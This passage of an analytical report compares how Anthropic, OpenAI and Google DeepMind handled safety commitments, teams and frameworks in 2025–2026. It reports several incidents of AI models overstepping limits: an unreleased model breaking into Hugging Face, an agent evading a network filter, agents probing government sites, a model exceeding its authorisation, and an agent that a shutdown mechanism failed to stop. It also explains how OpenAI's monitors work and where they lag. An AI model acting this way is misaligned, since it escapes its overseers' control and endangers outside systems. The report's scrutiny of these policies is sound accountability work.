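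| 3.4 | 8 July | Excluded steady or slowing overall progress from the automated-research threshold, even if AI tools were contributing a great deal; limited guaranteed access to unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees |

The July change to the threshold matters because Anthropic's delay promises and its requirement for outside review both depend on the threshold. Outside review is required only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the trust requests a review. It isn't clear whether Anthropic has since crossed a threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary, cites a November Financial Times report that the company had activated part of the policy.

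Version 3 also added some useful obligations. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If a report relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from competitors' models, the company's board and the trust must both approve it. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one goal in October, nearly three months early, with an automated system for finding ways round its biological-weapons filters. These goals are easier to check than many of the old promises, but Anthropic chooses them itself and calls them "public goals", not hard commitments.

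### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic's post announcing its rewritten policy, gives three reasons for the change. First, thresholds had proved ambiguous. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not claim that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. A report by the research institute RAND had called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". The policy itself adds that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

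These reasons don't all support the same change. Ambiguous thresholds call for better tests or a wider safety margin, and Anthropic says it had dealt with doubtful cases by applying the safeguards anyway. The old policy would have required a pause if adequate safeguards were impossible, so the difficulty of providing them is as much a reason to keep the promise as to drop it. Only the argument about less careful rivals justifies making a delay depend on Anthropic's lead. That argument is serious, but the company acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

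Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had pushed for the change, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he acknowledged that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this impression. On LessWrong, a forum for people in the field, one commenter on the post wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding in this way.

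Outside analysts also read the old text as a promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, described that text as a commitment to pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word. Karnofsky is right that the policy allowed revision, but a promise that a company can withdraw as soon as it becomes hard to keep gives outsiders little protection. Some Anthropic staff had apparently presented it as a much stronger commitment.

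California's SB 53 may not fill the gap. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so a breach of the RSP does not necessarily breach the framework the law requires the company to follow. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised the compliance framework as weaker, with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes Calvin's criticism and Amodei's reply, which lists costly decisions such as supporting SB 53, delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Amodei fairly answers the charge that Anthropic never puts safety before revenue, but he doesn't address Calvin's point about what the company is bound to do.

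### Two resignations

The safeguards researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned on 9 February 2026, about two weeks before version 3.0. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was "in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, at Anthropic and in wider society. He planned to write and to study poetry. Sharma did not name a decision he opposed or a commitment that Anthropic had broken, though the letter is often read as an accusation against the company.

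Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September, gave a more direct warning about the technology, writing in his posts that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity in the company had vested, so speaking out probably cost him money. That makes his sincerity easier to believe, though it has no bearing on whether his forecast is accurate. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. This makes public departures like these somewhat easier, and a developer whose former staff stay silent may simply have stricter contracts.

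### The draft federal bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill on advanced AI that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed that it had shared the text and defended it. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the federal government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

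Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal body could order a suspension. Independent evaluators would assess developers periodically and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law".

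Critics doubted that Anthropic's bill would be a strong federal law. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, objected that stop orders would lapse after 45 days and that the government would then have to prove its whole case again. He also found a clause apparently meant to prevent states from halting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, though a drafting error made it ineffective.

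Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favourable. Quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered. He thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, but better on auditors' access to information. Bullock and Wiblin both understood why Anthropic might not want to give the executive branch broad powers. The Trump administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But fear of a hostile administration doesn't explain why states should lose their powers too. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court, which would keep the judge as a check without letting one federal official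 decide whether any case is brought.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. His statement appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to revise the section on state law so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models, but he did not offer to let states halt a model themselves. According to Wiblin, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better but attributed the problem to communication.

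Amodei's November essay went further than Cimino's reply. He proposed letting regulators block a model's training and internal use as well as its release, and requiring companies to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had already begun to do voluntarily. He also opposed broad pre-emption of state laws, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If Anthropic puts these principles into a new bill, it will be asking Congress for considerably more than it did in October.

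## OpenAI

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a non-profit. It is now a business controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, and its stated mission is still to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Some of its safety promises have been unusually specific. In 2023 it promised a safety team a fixed share of its computing power. Its rules also called for a halt in development if a model reached a certain danger level, and one did in 2026.

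### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Alignment researchers need computing power to train large models and test how they behave.

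OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had in July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI added more. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 1,000 two years later, the team's 20 units would be 2% of the total. OpenAI also spread the 20% over four years without giving a schedule. An even split would have given the team 5 units in the first year.

OpenAI apparently did not give the team even the computing power it had promised. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received the promised amount and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike supported part of their account when he wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

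Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it and moved the remaining members to other research groups. In *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had also been disagreeing with the company's leaders, according to Fortune (2025).

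### Departures and closed teams

The claim that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff left in 2024 comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who joined in 2022 and quit in April 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that the group had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16. His count covered people working on long-term risks and left out staff who handled the safety of existing products. The article named eight people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Adding Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo makes 11, fairly close to the 14 departures implied by his figures, though he may not have counted all of them among the 30.

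More people left over the following months. Schulman, who had led alignment work, joined Anthropic. Lilian Weng, who led safety, left in November 2024. Steven Adler, another safety researcher, announced his departure in January 2025 and called the race to AGI a risky gamble.

OpenAI closed two more teams. In October 2024 it disbanded AGI Readiness, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, as its head, Miles Brundage, resigned. In February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded Mission Alignment, a team of six or seven people set up in 2024 to promote the company's mission among staff and the public.

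After a team closes, its members can continue its work elsewhere in the company. But Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment all dealt with questions beyond the next product, the kind of work most easily set aside to meet launch deadlines.

### The teams today

OpenAI now divides its technical safety work mainly between two groups, Safety Systems and Alignment. Its survey answers to the Future of Life Institute don't include team sizes, so they don't show whether the company has replaced the people it lost in 2024. Turnover has continued at the top. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* mentions that the safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, left and that three researchers were dismissed.

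The work of these teams is better documented than their size. In August 2026, OpenAI described a new system for monitoring models during training and testing. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes.

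When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A model could continue for about an hour after the system first detects a problem. It can attack another computer in minutes, so OpenAI still depends on barriers that keep the model off the internet.

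Monitoring requires a substantial amount of additional computing power, equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This has little in common with the 20% promised in 2023 to the Superalignment team, which was meant to spend its share on research into controlling future models. The computing power needed for monitoring rises and falls with how much the company uses its current models.

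Before the summer, OpenAI mainly monitored its internal coding agents and its largest training runs, and it did not cover every run in which a model used tools. By November it was monitoring all internal deployments that used tools.

### Money and access for outside researchers

OpenAI's largest specific gift to outside alignment research is the $7.5 million it announced in February 2026 for the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. The fund supports alignment researchers in universities and elsewhere and selects projects through its own process, which gives the researchers more independence from OpenAI than a fellowship inside the company would. At the rates Anthropic offers its 2026 fellows, $7.5 million would pay for about 60 four-month fellowships, including computing costs.

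The Researcher Access Program offers much less. Researchers can apply for up to $1,000 in API credits, the same amount that Anthropic usually gives.

In April 2026, OpenAI also announced a pilot Safety Fellowship, to run from September 2026 to February 2027. It offers a stipend, computing support and mentors from the company. Fellows receive API credits but no access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they cannot study an unreleased model or examine how the company trained it.

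The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend far more than these sums. In October 2025, as part of the company's restructuring, it committed $25 billion to health and to technical work on "AI resilience", meaning society's ability to withstand the risks of AI. It did not say how it would divide the money between the two areas or set a timetable. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on several programmes, including AI resilience.

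The $25 billion is a pledge, and so was the $1 billion when the foundation announced it. Even at $1 billion a year, the foundation would need 25 years to fulfil the larger pledge, and its wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, so its ability to pay depends on the company's commercial success. AI resilience also covers subjects such as biosecurity and the protection of children, so outside alignment researchers can expect only part of that funding. The $7.5 million is a better basis for comparison with other developers because it has a named recipient and purpose, though the announcement doesn't show how much has reached researchers.

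### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and described it as a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). Under this version, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical in each area of risk. With safeguards in place, a model had to be rated medium or below for OpenAI to release it, and high or below for OpenAI to develop it further.

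The second version, from April 2025, is still the latest that OpenAI is known to have published. It has only two thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
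| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

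The High and Critical thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cover only risks of severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI must have adequate security controls while it develops a model that reaches the High threshold. If the model reaches that threshold in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must contain the risks during development too, even if it never plans to release the model.

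The 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the tracked risks, so a model that became dangerously good at manipulating people would no longer cross a threshold that requires OpenAI to delay it. OpenAI now handles persuasion through limits on political uses, investigations of misuse and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, according to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, but acknowledged that current models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

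### The promise to halt

The framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. On paper, this is firmer than Anthropic's current promise to delay, because it doesn't depend on which developer is ahead. It also covers biological weapons and hacking, while Anthropic's promise applies only to models that can largely automate AI research.

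However, OpenAI didn't define the Critical standard when it made this promise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, pointed this out at the time. The halt can end once OpenAI has written a standard, and the company decides whether it is strict enough. Another section also requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, but OpenAI judges whether they do.

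A separate clause lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. For example, if OpenAI used five layers of protection and the competitor released a similar model with two, OpenAI could drop to three, well below what it had previously considered necessary. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed OpenAI among four developers that had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

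### Who makes the decision

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews a model's test results and safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing or call for stronger protections, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. The institute's recommendation to remove this power is reasonable, because the executives who can overrule the group would also lose revenue from a delay.

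The main check at OpenAI is the board's Safety and Security Committee. In October 2025, when Delaware's attorney general agreed to OpenAI's restructuring, the company accepted that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release. The earlier framework did not spell out this power as clearly. However, the committee is part-time and relies on the company for most of its information. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November account of its procedures, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release, but states only that the advisory group and the committee "may" take part in these decisions.

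The Preparedness Framework's legal force is also uncertain. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's law and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026). It applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which also contains practices that go beyond the law. As with Anthropic's two documents, a regulator may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary document, here the Preparedness Framework.

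### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical rules in August 2026, shortly after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR later investigated the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in another unreleased model, Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model.

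On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full abilities.

OpenAI only partly followed the rule on halting development. By 18 August, many Astra jobs were still on hold, but training and testing that met the new security requirements had continued. The company could defend this by saying that its assessment was still preliminary and that it had begun to specify stronger controls. But the framework requires extreme caution with models "forecasted to reach" the Critical level. Under a stricter reading, OpenAI would have stopped all development until it had set out a complete Critical standard. Outsiders could have judged the decision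 more easily if the company had published that standard before resuming work.

The timing of the framework's revision is a clearer problem. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that much of the framework dated from 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version before it confirmed Astra's rating, or by mid-November. The company had stated an expectation, not a firm promise, but it had foreseen the need for new rules and still released a Critical model under the old ones.

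### The training pauses

Several of OpenAI's pauses involved reinforcement learning (RL), a training stage in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. The list below also includes a cancelled release.

| Time (2026) | What OpenAI stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Running advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet | The Hugging Face incident |
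| From early August | Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | Possible Critical hacking ability |
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Time to strengthen test environments and monitoring |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Need for more evidence that its models were aligned |
| September | All other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Further incidents involving its agents |
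| October | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failures in internal safety tests |

Accounts of the September pause differ. The Press Trust of India traced it to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. In either case, the restrictions OpenAI introduced in August had not been enough.

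These pauses disrupted OpenAI's work. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that, according to Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, staff could not continue their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. But most of the pauses followed an incident or a sudden jump in a model's abilities. They show that the company will stop when it finds a problem, but they give less reason to think it will find the next one before harm occurs.

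The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of foresight. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorisation. OpenAI therefore gave up a planned release because of its own tests. The decision also fits the framework, which allows the company to argue that a powerful model is safe because it consistently follows instructions, since that argument is weaker for a model that exceeds its authority.

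OpenAI's leaders chose to make the two-week RL pause; no fixed threshold in the framework required it. In its November account, the company described stricter standing rules. It now tests whether its strongest models can escape their isolated environments, and it believes it should train advanced models without live internet access. It has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. If OpenAI puts these rules into a revised framework, outsiders will be better able to predict what it will do next time.

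### Zoë Hitzig's resignation over advertising

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI on 9 February 2026, the same day Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic. She had spent two years helping to guide safety policies and shape how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). In a guest essay for the New York Times, she wrote that she was leaving over the introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT.

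Hitzig did not object to all advertising, since models are expensive to run. But she worried that advertisers would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and careers. She thought the company might already be trying to increase the time people spent with the chatbot, which could make them more dependent on it. Scripps News quoted her warning that advertising could influence users in ways "we don’t have the tools to understand, let alone prevent."

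OpenAI said that it would label advertisements and that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig doubted that this would last because, in her view, the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2026). OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News' request for comment.

Her argument was a prediction, and she didn't claim that OpenAI had already broken its advertising rules. But OpenAI no longer tracks the risk she described under its Preparedness Framework. If advertising gradually made ChatGPT more manipulative, OpenAI would have to notice and correct this through its ordinary product rules, which would be subject to the same commercial pressure.

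### David Robinson's resignation over safety culture

David Robinson resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years at OpenAI. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. He argued that this could not work for systems that could cause irreversible harm, and that the rush from one launch to the next left too little time for care. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reported that his examples included the Hugging Face attack and a later case in which a shutdown mechanism failed to stop an agent. He had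 considered staying to press for change, but decided that the company's pace made this almost impossible.

Robinson proposed that AI companies learn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which use several independent protections so that one failure does not cause a disaster. Robinson also proposed that they wait to build much more capable models until scientists can establish that such models will behave safely when nobody is watching.

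OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators, improving its monitoring, and pausing training or holding back models when it needed to slow down. Its pauses support that reply, and its use of several layers of protection partly meets Robinson's first proposal. But he wanted the company to prove its methods were safe before it built a more capable model. OpenAI has agreed to stop when its safeguards fall behind, but not to wait for the new science that Robinson considers necessary.

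## Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models. It was formed in 2023, when Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind, a London research company it had bought in 2014. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, which are independent, Google DeepMind is a division of a company with well over 100,000 employees. Google can move the division's safety staff elsewhere in the company, protects the division's models with shared security systems, and publishes the safety framework that covers them.

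In August 2026, co-founder Demis Hassabis handed over leadership of the division to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who is also Google's chief AI architect. Hassabis wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would advise Kavukcuoglu and work with Google's chief executive on global questions about AGI. Some employees saw the change as a further weakening of a once-independent unit, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

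### The safety teams

The AGI Safety and Alignment team is Google DeepMind's main group looking for technical ways to prevent severe harm from AI. The recruitment post *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* describes two areas of work. AGI Alignment covers interpretability and "amplified oversight", the use of AI to help people judge work that is too complex for them to check unaided. Frontier Safety develops and implements the company's safety framework.

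Rohin Shah heads the team. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he said he expected researchers to foresee problems and be able to work on many of them now. He accepted that methods might fail once systems became powerful enough to take over. His view is more hopeful than that of David Robinson at OpenAI, and it depends on testing weaker models thoroughly and acting on the results.

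An outside directory, Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, divides the work more finely. Its list includes teams for interpretability, risk assessment and loss of control, and another for mitigations such as refusal training and account bans. A count of everyone listed would therefore include some people who would be classed as safeguards staff at Anthropic.

### The responsibility team's move

Google DeepMind also had an AI responsibility team of about 90 people, who tested models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and studied how chatbots affect their users. In August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move the team to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The move was due in early September.

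Team members feared that they would lose their independence and their access to Gemini's developers. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but the company refused, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises the Journal's report. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that staff worried about their ability to spot cybersecurity threats in new models.

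Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would give them more influence over models and products. Helen King, the vice president in charge of the team, promised it would keep its remit, headcount, computing power and access to DeepMind. She also said publishing research externally would remain important, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, a Russian summary of reporting by Quartz.

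Google's earlier reasoning supports the staff's concern. In April 2024, it moved responsible-AI teams from its research arm into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled" (*Building for our AI future*). Testers can gain independence by reporting to someone outside the group that builds the model, so leaving DeepMind isn't necessarily a step backwards. But global affairs is an odd choice if independence is the aim, because it argues Google's case to governments, and a finding that Gemini could help someone make a biological weapon would make that harder.

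### How large the teams are

In August 2024, a researcher on the AGI safety team estimated that 30 to 50 people worked on AGI alignment and frontier safety, depending on who was counted. By one way of counting, the group had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, nearly doubling in under two years. The researcher's estimate excluded people working on the safety of existing products or on adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it misbehave).

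These figures are now more than two years old. They can still show how much the choice of boundaries matters, using the workforce of about 4,000 that Olson mentioned:

| Who counts | People | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI alignment and frontier safety, low estimate | 30 | 0.8% |
| AGI alignment and frontier safety, high estimate | 50 | 1.3% |
| The high estimate and the responsibility team | 140 | 3.5% |

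The last row combines figures from 2024 and 2026, so it is only an illustration. When the responsibility team leaves DeepMind, the count falls from 140 to 50, even if all 90 people keep doing the same work. A count for Google as a whole would still include them, but safety staff would be a tiny share of a workforce that also includes advertising sales and map-making.

Shared services also make Google DeepMind's safety staff hard to count. Anthropic had to reassign product engineers to security in 2026, while Google protects its model weights partly with infrastructure that serves the entire company. Google's central Trust and Safety team also tests AI products. An engineer who secures a data centre may protect both Gemini and Gmail, and nobody outside Google can tell what fraction of that job is AI safety. A low share of safety staff at Google DeepMind may therefore reflect that Google does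 some of this work elsewhere in the company.

### Ties to outside researchers

Google DeepMind has close personal ties to the safety field. Neel Nanda, who leads its interpretability work, has mentored many newcomers through MATS, a short training programme. The Causal Incentives Working Group, which Shallow Review lists among the safety teams, includes DeepMind staff and university researchers who publish together. Both arrangements give outsiders experienced collaborators, though the university researchers have more freedom than MATS participants to choose their own questions.

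The UK AI Security Institute has also tested Google's models. In December 2025, it and Google DeepMind expanded their partnership to include joint research on topics such as monitoring a model's written-out reasoning. Joint research is a closer tie than a contract for pre-release testing because the institute can help decide what to study.

The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with a safety research fund of $5–15 million a year, but cites a third-party website, which is weak evidence for the fund's size or even its existence. It is also unclear who can apply and on what terms. The figure should be compared with OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project only if Google's own terms confirm it.

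### Capability levels in the Frontier Safety Framework

Google published its safety framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times. The latest version listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page is 3.1, from April 2026. The framework sets Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm if Google took no precautions. For each level, Google recommends how well a developer should protect the model's weights, using a scale based on RAND's. The table summarises the levels in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

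| Area | What a model at the critical level does | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding severe harm | 2+ |
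| Accelerating AI research | Has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond its historical rate | 3 |
| Automating AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

Google runs "early warning" tests to find out how close a model is to a critical level, and sets an alert threshold slightly below that level. If a model crosses the alert threshold, Google prepares a response plan. If it reaches the critical level, staff also have to write a safety case for its release. The process is reasonably clear, but the thresholds are less so. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not define severe harm with a number.

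Level 2+ adds protections against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google introduced this standard eleven months after Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its own ASL-3 standard covers. But Google only recommends these levels and can accept weaker security if it judges that adequate.

### Manipulation, misalignment and internal use

The first version of the Frontier Safety Framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. In February 2025, Google added deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Version 3.0, released that September, added harmful manipulation and more oversight of models used inside the company, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. It also covered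 models that might resist shutdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025).

Google began to track manipulation about five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. The addition is modest, since Google calls the new level exploratory and expects to revise it. But a Gemini model that became dangerously persuasive would face a formal review before release.

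Version 3.1 added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One of these levels concerns misalignment. A model reaches it when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google then has to assess the risk periodically, including the risk from "high-risk" internal uses such as automating AI research or building security systems.

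The rules for internal use have a large gap. If a model reaches a critical level for weapons, hacking or manipulation, Google requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. It can keep training the model and using it internally without those safeguards, as long as it considers the weights secure enough.

### The weaker promise to pause

In the first version, Google said it would pause deployment or development, or take other steps to keep a model below the critical level, if the model reached an alert threshold before the right protections were ready. Because it allowed other steps, this promise was softer than OpenAI's commitment to halt. Version 3.1 contains no explicit promise to pause. It allows further development of a model that has reached a critical level if the model's security is adequate, and release if the remaining risk is also acceptable.

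This still implies that Google would have to stop if it judged the security inadequate, but the company can call its security adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Google can also consider competitors when deciding whether to release a model. If Gemini reached the critical level for biological weapons after a rival had released an equally capable model with poor safeguards, Google could argue that releasing Gemini would add little risk. The rival could use the same argument about Gemini, and neither company would have a reason to improve its safeguards. OpenAI's version of this clause at least requires a public announcement and safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

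Hassabis has said he would support a coordinated pause, and in September 2026 he backed Amodei's call to slow AI development. His support may have some influence on other companies, but he no longer runs Google DeepMind, and the company's framework doesn't commit it to slowing down even if everyone else does.

### Who can stop a release

Under version 3.1, Google can publicly release a model that has reached a critical or tracked level only after "the appropriate governance function" decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google doesn't name this body or list its members. Readers can't tell whether Kavukcuoglu sits on it or whether it can reject a release he wants.

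A new section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and a way to escalate concerns, but is only a paragraph long. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the tracked levels and tighter security but called this section "thin". The Future of Life Institute recommended an executive risk officer and an independent audit. Such an officer would help only if they could block a release without being overruled by the executives responsible for it.

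### The missing safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. The card appeared about three weeks later. Google said that the March version was experimental and that documentation would follow when the model became generally available, but anyone with the Gemini app could already use it by the time the card appeared.

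In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them. Under the commitments, companies should be open about their testing and the part outsiders play in it, but there is no deadline, so publishing a safety report three weeks late isn't a clear breach. The complaint was still reasonable, because a safety report is meant to help people judge a model, and the public was using this model before they could read its report.

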